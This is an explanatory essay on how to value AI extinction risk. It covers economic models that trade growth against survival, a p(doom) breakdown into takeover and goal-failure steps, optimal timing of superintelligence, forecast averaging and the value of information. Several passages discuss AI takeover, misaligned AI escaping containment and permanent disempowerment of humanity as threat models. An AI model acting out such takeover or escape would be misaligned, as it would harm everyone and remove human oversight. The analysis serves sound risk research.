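Using the American value for everyone on Earth would give $830 trillion. People in poorer countries can't pay as much for safety because their incomes are lower, so a calculation based on their own choices would give a much smaller figure. The smaller figure wouldn't mean that their lives matter less.

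Values derived from small risks may not apply to extinction. A worker who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying wouldn't accept $10 million for certain death. People also can't pay more than they have, and each further dollar is harder to give up. The $100,000 figure is therefore a rough guide for a 1% risk and a poor one for a 50% risk.

Extinction also differs from many separate deaths, even when the expected share of people killed and its money value are the same. If 10,000 people each face their own 1% risk of death, about 100 die and the rest can look after the children and carry on the work. A single 1% risk shared by all of humanity will probably kill nobody, but it has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suggest that humanity should perhaps be more cautious about a shared risk than individuals are about their own, because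 when people die separately, the survivors can have children and replace them.

### Trading growth against survival

People might accept some danger if AI made them much richer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) assumes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year for as long as people use it, and that each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. Under these assumptions, people should stop using AI when the expected loss from another year's risk exceeds the benefit of another year's growth.

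Jones spreads the $10 million value of a life over 40 remaining years, so a year of life is worth $250,000, or about six times average annual US consumption. A 1% chance of losing that year is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain from the AI, so people should start using it. As they get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to their consumption, and they should stop using the AI when a year is worth ten times what they consume annually.

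How soon they reach that point depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With 2 or 3, well-being approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

| Risk aversion | Years of AI use | Increase in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
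| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people shouldn't use the AI at all, whichever row describes them. The risk then costs 12% of consumption from the start, more than the 10% gain.

If risk aversion is 2, the average American's well-being in Jones's model is 6 on a scale with a ceiling of 7. Even infinite wealth would justify a one-off gamble only if the chance of extinction were below one in seven. Poorer people are further from the ceiling, so they have more reason to take the gamble.

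Jones finds, however, that much larger risks could be worth taking if AI also cured diseases and made people live longer, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does. Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, allows for economic growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

### Four parts of p(doom)

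Growiec and Prettner also include AI that goes wrong some time after taking control. They divide p(doom), which they define as extinction or permanent disempowerment, into four parts:

- p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people.
- p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions.
- p₃ is the chance that its goals are wrong from the beginning.
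- p₄ is the chance that its goals are right at first but it can't correct them when circumstances change.

The total covers both ways of failing:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

They chose values that roughly reproduce the published estimates of well-known people. The last column, calculated from these values, is the chance that AI takes over and everything goes well.

| Whose p(doom) the row imitates | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) | Good takeover |
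|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | – | 95% | 0% |
| Hendrycks | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 85% | 1% |
| Kokotajlo | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 73% | 3% |
| Hinton | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% | 15% |
| Bengio | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 6% |
| Amodei | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 11% |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 65% |
| Superforecasters | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% | 2% |
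| LeCun | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Nobody in the table gave these four values. Growiec and Prettner write that, to their knowledge, no one had asked experts for them. Carlsmith's reviewers had estimated some similar steps, but none of his premises was about an AI whose goals are right at first and fail later. The table still illustrates what a single p(doom) leaves out. The Bengio and Musk rows have similar chances of doom, but the chance of a good takeover is ten times as high in the Musk row.

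Growiec and Prettner then calculate the highest chance of immediate extinction worth accepting to raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. They discount future well-being by 3% a year. The highest acceptable chance is 0.28% with a risk aversion of 1.5, their preferred assumption. It is 45% with a risk aversion of 1 and about 0.001% with a risk aversion of 2.

The 0.28% limit depends heavily on how much they assume life is worth today. Their published results imply that current consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times annual consumption, while Jones puts it at six times. Using Jones's figure in the same equations raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

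They also calculate how much consumption people would give up to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With a risk aversion of 1 and the same growth and discounting, it is 87.5% every year, forever. An economy growing by 30% a year would make up for that cut in about seven years, which is why the cut can be worthwhile in the model. But people would begin with an eighth of what they could otherwise consume, and many might not survive on that.

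### Deaths while people wait

During a delay that makes AI safer, people who might have benefited from it die. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He gives them an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If it succeeds, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching with an extinction risk of x then increases life expectancy if

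(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If life expectancy rose only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

That comparison assumes people must launch immediately or never. If safety research reduces the risk over time, launching later may be better than either. The table lists some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The rate of progress is the share of the remaining risk that research removes each year.

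| Progress per year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Discounting future years of life by 3% a year makes caution more attractive, because most of the 1,400 years are far away. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching.

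Several of these delays are probably too short even if only existing people count. The basic model turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant 2.5% chance of death each year. But 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people are young. With 0.75% in the same formula, the best delay for a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress rises from 8 months to about 11 years. The true figure would be a little lower, since death rates would rise as today's population aged.

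In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper expects people to quote its calculation in support of acceleration, although the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom doesn't claim that only existing people matter, and he warns that other considerations could change the best date.

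### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom had argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He reached a different conclusion then because he was counting future people. If the world kept its present population for another million years, and people lived to 80, about 100 trillion more people would be born. A 1% chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 1 trillion lives, about 12,000 times the expected loss of 83 million among people now alive. Bostrom's estimates are far larger because they include people living around other stars or as digital minds.

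Toby Ord, who puts the risk from AI this century at one in ten, makes a similar case in *The Precipice*. He thinks people matter equally no matter when they live, so most of what extinction would destroy lies in the future. He adds that humanity may be the only species in the universe able to act for moral reasons.

Discounting can remove nearly all of this future's value from the calculation. At 3% a year, a constant benefit that lasts forever is worth only about 33 times its yearly amount, so a million years of civilisation counts for little more than a generation. One life today would outweigh about 2.6 million lives 500 years from now. Ord and many other philosophers find that indefensible, because a person's date of birth doesn't make their suffering or happiness less real. They do accept discounting for the chance that future people may never exist.

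David Thorstad uses that reason against the argument from future people. Suppose humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction every century. If it survives this one, it can expect 1 / 0.2 = 5 centuries in total, counting the present one. Reducing this century's risk from 20% to 19% therefore gains 1% of five centuries, or five years. Eliminating this century's risk gains 20% of five centuries, or one century. That gain is the same however high the constant risk is, because a higher risk leaves a shorter future to save.

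Someone who believes both that risk is very high and that the future is enormous must expect the risk to fall soon and stay low. If it fell to 0.1% per century after this one, the expected future would be 1,000 centuries long, and the same one-point reduction would add ten centuries instead of five years. A safe superintelligence might lower the risk by protecting people from other dangers, but it might also create new ones. Thorstad doubts that anyone has good enough evidence to expect such a large and lasting fall.

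Another problem is that very large futures can make tiny probabilities decisive. Suppose a donor can save a million people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing a future for 10³⁰ people. The second option saves a billion billion people in expectation, but many would think it absurd to let a million die for it.

One way to handle tiny probabilities of enormous losses is to ignore any probability below some limit, such as one in a billion. But if 10 million people could each reduce extinction risk by one in 10 billion, together they would reduce it by one in a thousand, yet each person following this rule would ignore their own contribution. Another way is to cap how much value a future can have, as economists cap the value of wealth when they assume relative risk aversion above 1. Both approaches have awkward consequences, and philosophers haven't agreed on either.

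A 1% risk isn't tiny in this sense, and people routinely take precautions against much smaller ones. The problem arises when someone justifies a project with almost no chance of success by pointing to trillions of future lives. Nobody can tell whether such a chance is one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion, and the difference changes the expected gain a thousandfold.

Shulman and Thornley conclude in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base policy on future people in this way, because the argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

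### Whether extinction is worse than the deaths

Some philosophers deny that the absence of future people is a loss. Jan Narveson argues that people have duties to make others happy but no duty to create happy people. On this view, if everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity would end and nobody would have been wronged. Extinction caused by AI would still be terrible, but only because it would kill 8.3 billion people against their will.

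Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and humanity could last for millions of years.

David Benatar goes further than Narveson. He thinks coming into existence always harms a person, so a world without people would be better than one with them. But he doesn't want anyone killed, and he accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children. Even he would regard an AI that killed everyone as greatly harming its victims.

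These views affect which AI outcomes matter most. A 1% chance that 99% of people die means 82 million expected deaths, almost the same as the 83 million from a 1% chance of extinction. On Narveson's view the two risks are nearly equal, but on Parfit's the risk of extinction is far worse. Permanent disempowerment would add little to a count of deaths if few people died, but for someone concerned with the whole future it could be nearly as bad as extinction.

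### What the money buys

A large expected loss doesn't by itself justify spending money, because the money may not reduce it. If an asteroid had a 20% chance of destroying the Earth and nothing could deflect it, spending on deflection would be pointless. But it would be well worth spending $10 billion to halve a 0.1% risk of human extinction. At $10 million per life, that reduction of 0.05 percentage points is worth $5,000 per person, or $1.7 trillion for the United States alone.

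In Jones's model of safety spending, there is a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Half of that risk can't be removed. Spending a year's economic output (GDP) on safety would halve the removable half, and spending a second year's output would halve it again. Counting only people now alive, Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

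Jones's figure falls to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. When he varied several assumptions at once, the average was 8.1%, but in a third of cases the best amount to spend was zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said he couldn't give an exact figure.

Spending 15.8% of GDP appears too high given the value he places on a life. Spending that much for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American and reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 version of the model seems to compare the benefit with one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten. If this is corrected, his central assumptions would justify no spending on a 1% risk, and the risk would have to be about 10% to justify spending 15.8% of GDP.

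Safety spending could still be worthwhile. Jones's assumption that it takes a year's GDP to halve the removable risk is a guess, and the first few billion dollars could achieve far more per dollar than the trillions after them. Reducing extinction risk by one in a million is worth $10 per person, or $3.4 billion for the United States. A research programme that achieved this for less would be worth its cost even if we counted only the benefit to Americans alive today.

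Nobody has measured how much any programme reduces the risk of extinction. Some work described as safety research might increase it, for example by making AI more useful and encouraging companies to release it sooner. Two people who agree that the risk is 10% could therefore disagree about whether to fund the same project.

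## How far the expected loss moves with the inputs

The expected loss from extinction is a product, so doubling any one of the probabilities in it doubles the loss. The effect of an input's uncertainty therefore depends on the ratio between the top and bottom of its credible range, not the difference in percentage points. Raising the chance of extinction if such an AI arrives from 1% to 2% doubles expected deaths, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds the same number of expected deaths but increases the total by only 2%.

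The table shows expected deaths in a population of 8.3 billion. The columns give the chance that nobody survives if superintelligence arrives, which combines p(M given A) and p(E given M).

| Chance of arrival this century | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 million | 42 million | 415 million | 2.1 billion |
| 80% | 7 million | 66 million | 664 million | 3.3 billion |
| 95% | 8 million | 79 million | 789 million | 3.9 billion |

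The middle row uses the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 80% chance of AGI before 2100 as a stand-in for the chance of superintelligence. Moving down a column raises expected deaths 1.9 times, while moving across a row raises them 500 times. A higher probability of arrival can't raise expected deaths much for someone who already puts it at 50%, because that probability can at most double.

Both ranges exclude some published views. Davidson's formula, with its most sceptical setting, gave a 9% chance of AGI over the next century, and including that figure would widen the range for arrival to about elevenfold. But adding Thorstad's and Yudkowsky's views would widen the conditional range to more than 100,000-fold.

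### When the date matters

The date of arrival makes little difference over a century but a large one over shorter periods. The panel's median expert implied about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, while a person who trusts the AI Futures Project's dates might say 90%, or 4.5 times as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, assuming rapid instead of slow progress also made more difference in the short run, multiplying the panel's median risk of catastrophe by 12.5 for 2030 but only by 5 for 2100.

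With discounting, the expected loss also depends on the date. At 3% a year, a death in 2100 counts for about an eighth as much as a death in 2030.

An early arrival also leaves less time to prepare, which should raise the chance of catastrophe given arrival. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He thought the risk might be 90% or more if nobody had worked on alignment. He used Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for this century as his lower limit, because Ord had assumed that people would put serious effort into safety first. McAleese supposed that each further year of alignment research removes about one percentage point of risk, so solving the problem would take about 50 years.

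McAleese guesses that the risk is 42% if superintelligence arrives in 2030 and 12% if it arrives in 2060. Suppose one person gives a 95% chance of arrival this century, probably around 2030, and another gives 50%, probably around 2060. If both used the same conditional risk, their joint probabilities would differ by a factor of 1.9. With McAleese's figures, the joint probabilities are 40% and 6%, a factor of nearly seven.

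Varying only the chance that superintelligence arrives this century can mislead, because slow technical progress or a long ban would make arrival less likely and also give researchers more time if it arrived anyway.

A delay exposes people to other dangers that a safe superintelligence might have prevented. McAleese separates risks that build up every year, such as asteroids and nuclear war, from the one-off risks of introducing a new technology. Using Ord's estimates, he puts the first kind at about 0.003 percentage points a year, roughly 300 times less than the one point that a year of alignment research would remove. The second kind, from engineered pandemics and other new technologies, adds up to about 8% over the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. Spread evenly, this is 0.08 points a year, about a twelfth of what research would remove. On these figures, delay would stop being worthwhile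 if research became about twelve times less productive, or if the other technologies were far more dangerous than Ord thought.

The result depends on the figure of one point a year, which nobody has measured. Alignment research done decades early may concern the wrong kind of AI, so a year of work just before arrival could be worth several earlier ones. Computer hardware also gets cheaper with time. McAleese thinks this would let more and smaller teams build superintelligence, including some that couldn't afford safety staff. If that effect were strong enough, a later arrival could be more dangerous than an early one.

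### Combining slow and rapid progress

The panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress, 2% and 10% by 2100, already allow for some of this link between speed and danger. To get one forecast from them, let q be the chance of rapid progress to 2030 and suppose that progress is otherwise slow. The chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 is then

2% × (1 − q) + 10% × q = 2% + 8% × q

| Chance of rapid progress (q) | Chance of global catastrophe by 2100 |
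|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 80% | 8.4% |

Each increase of ten percentage points in q adds 0.8 percentage points of risk, and varying q can change the risk at most fivefold. Progress may fall between the two cases, and the risk would then presumably lie between 2% and 10%.

The panel hasn't supplied a usable value for q. The closest figure is quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's introduction to the panel. The average expert predicted that 23% of panellists will say the state of AI by 2030 most closely matches the rapid scenario. Using 23% as q would give 3.8%, but the 23% is a predicted share of votes, not a probability of rapid progress.

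Combining medians also gives only an approximate result. Suppose three experts give 2%, 1% and 5% for slow progress and 4%, 10% and 30% for rapid progress. The medians are 2% and 10%, as in the panel, so the formula gives 6% when q is 50%. The experts' own combined forecasts are 3%, 5.5% and 17.5%, with a median of 5.5% and a mean of 8.7%. The formula's result is close to the median here but well below the mean, which is needed to calculate an expected loss.

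### Averaging people who disagree

Suppose someone trusts two forecasters equally, and one puts the chance of extinction at 1% and the other at 50%. The arithmetic mean is 25.5%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, which is about 9%. The odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, so the calculation is

√(1/99 × 1/1) = 0.1005

0.1005 / (1 + 0.1005) = 9.1%

Expected deaths are 2.1 billion with the arithmetic mean and about 760 million with the geometric mean.

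The main argument for the geometric mean is that it makes more use of very confident forecasts. Suppose an outsider says 10% and an insider says one in 1,000. If the insider learns something and lowers their forecast to one in 10,000, the arithmetic mean stays at about 5%, while the geometric mean falls from 1.0% to 0.3%. The geometric mean has also done slightly better on ordinary questions, with a Brier score of 0.116 across about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, compared with 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the scores more than the choice of average did.

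Another argument for the geometric mean is that it handles new evidence consistently. If both forecasters see evidence that doubles the odds of extinction, the geometric mean is the same whether they update before or after averaging. The arithmetic mean is 34% if they update first and 41% if they average first. However, the evidence fits the second forecaster's view better than the first's, so the second forecaster should also get more weight. Raising that weight from half to 60% changes the 34% to 41%, which matches the result of averaging first.

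*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean of probabilities over the geometric mean of odds, which is equivalent to averaging log odds. In its main example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5% instead of the required 100%. The arithmetic mean gives each event a third.

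A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* objected to averaging probabilities with a lottery example. If nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten, the arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would lead a foolish person to buy a lot of tickets. The objection works only because everyone knows how lotteries work and can see that the tenth person is wrong, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge about superintelligence.

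If one of the two forecasters is right, and each is equally likely to be, the expected loss should use the arithmetic mean of their probabilities. Expected deaths are 83 million if the first is right and 4.15 billion if the second is. The average is 2.1 billion, or 25.5% of the world's 8.3 billion people. Using 9% instead would cut expected deaths by more than half without giving any reason to doubt the second forecaster.

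The choice of average matters most when somebody is extremely confident. Among the reviewers of Carlsmith's argument, Thorstad's overall estimate was one in five million and Kokotajlo's was 65%. The arithmetic mean of the two is 32.5%. The geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 0.06%, more than 500 times lower. A single sceptic could bring the geometric mean as close to zero as they liked by giving a low enough estimate.

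Neither average is right if the forecasters have separate evidence. If two people start at 50% and each independently finds a reason to lower their estimate to 25%, someone who knows both reasons should be at 10%, below either forecast. People who estimate the risk from AI have mostly read the same arguments, so they usually have little separate evidence to combine.

### Replacing single estimates with a range

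In an argument with several steps, the problem of averaging arises at every step. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which Bates wrote for a 2022 essay contest, replaced Carlsmith's single probability for each premise with the range of answers from a survey. The 42 respondents came from Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. They estimated the chance of each step towards an out-of-control AI permanently disempowering humanity, assuming someone builds AGI.

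Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer for every step and multiplied the answers together. A single low answer makes the product low, and high answers can't offset it because no probability exceeds one. Just over half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more.

| How the answers are combined | Risk |
|---|---|
| Average for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
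| Simulations, arithmetic mean | 9.7% |
| Simulations, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Each person's own answers multiplied, arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Each person's own answers multiplied, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

Bates used 1.6% as the headline figure and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Bates argues that most people who multiply the probabilities of such steps ignore how uncertain each one is, and so overestimate the risk.

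The first objection is that 1.6% is the wrong average for an expected loss. The arithmetic mean of the same simulations is six times higher, and multiplying the arithmetic means of the individual steps gives almost exactly the same number without simulation. The simulations show how widely the risk could vary, but accounting for that variation doesn't lower the expected loss.

Mixing different people's answers also distorts the result. Suppose one person gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation instead draws the answer for each step from one of the two people at random, the average falls to 2.6%, because most runs combine 10% answers with 99% answers. In Bates's survey, keeping each person's answers together raises the arithmetic mean from 9.7% to 17.3%. Bates accepts that correlation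 between answers is the method's biggest weakness, but found the correlations in the survey modest and thinks the general pattern would hold despite them.

The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few respondents. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question, as one reader suggested, raised it to about 7%. Other readers raised the familiar objection that Carlsmith's steps leave out some routes to catastrophe.

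None of these objections affects the finding that the risk could be very low or very high. But a government using the survey to estimate expected loss should start from about 17%, not 1.6%.

### Counting only extinction

The survey's 17% is the chance of permanent disempowerment, which some or most people might survive. Paul Christiano made a similar distinction in September 2026, in a statement that Axios quotes. He expects humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, but says only that most people "could die" if that happens.

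If the chance of permanent disempowerment, with or without deaths, is 10%, counting all of it as extinction gives 830 million expected deaths. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a quarter of takeovers would leave nobody alive, which lowers the chance of extinction to 2.5% and the expected deaths to 208 million. His critic's estimate of 78%, which includes near-extinction, gives about 650 million.

Takeovers that leave survivors can still kill a great many people, so an estimate that counts only extinction is a lower limit on expected deaths from AI. If another quarter of takeovers killed half of humanity, for example, that would add 104 million expected deaths to Greenblatt's 208 million.

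The forecasting panel's definition of catastrophe allows an even wider range of expected losses. Assuming even odds of rapid progress, the panel's median forecasts imply a 6% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity. Expected deaths could be anywhere from about 50 million, if such catastrophes kill just over a tenth of humanity, to about 500 million, if they kill everyone.

### Which information would help most

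Estimates of p(E given M) range from about 25% to 78%, a factor of three. If the chance of extinction given arrival ranges from 0.1% to 50%, most of that 500-fold range must come from p(M given A), the chance that superintelligence is misaligned and powerful enough to prevail. Better information about p(M given A) would therefore narrow the result most.

Bates compares the situation to buying a house in an area where one electrician did dangerous work. A house he wired has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and any other house has a 1% chance. The average risk across the area is of little use to an owner, who should first find out who wired the house. If it was the bad electrician, the owner should replace the wiring or sell, and if not, ordinary precautions are enough.

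The same calculation gives the value of finding out how risky superintelligence is. Suppose it is certain to arrive and the chance that it kills everyone is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. A delay would halve that chance, but 415 million people would die of diseases that a safe superintelligence could have cured.

| Expected deaths | No delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| If the risk is 1% | 83 million | 457 million |
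| If the risk is 50% | 4,150 million | 2,490 million |
| Average | 2,117 million | 1,473 million |

Without further information, delay is the better choice, with 1,473 million expected deaths. If people could learn the true risk before choosing, they would delay only when the risk was 50%. Expected deaths would then be 1,287 million, about 187 million fewer.

Information about arrival would be worth much less in this example. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of extinction given arrival is 25.5%, but the chance of arrival could be either 50% or 95%. The delay would prevent about 530 million expected deaths in the first case and 1 billion in the second. Both exceed the 415 million deaths it would cause, so learning which is true wouldn't change the decision.

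The most informative question within p(M given A) may be whether people could contain a misaligned AI. In Bates's survey, the self-described experts put the chance that people would fail to stop an already misbehaving AI at about three in four, while the other respondents put it at about one in two. The two groups mostly agreed about the other steps. Confidence in containment was also a large part of why the superforecasters gave a low estimate of the risk Carlsmith describes.

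Such information will be hard to get. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, even the top questions were expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. Researchers can test whether today's AI agents escape from restricted computers, but methods that contain those agents may not contain a superintelligence. The stakes can still justify the research. In the example above, a study with a one in twenty chance of revealing the true risk would be worth about 9 million lives in expectation.
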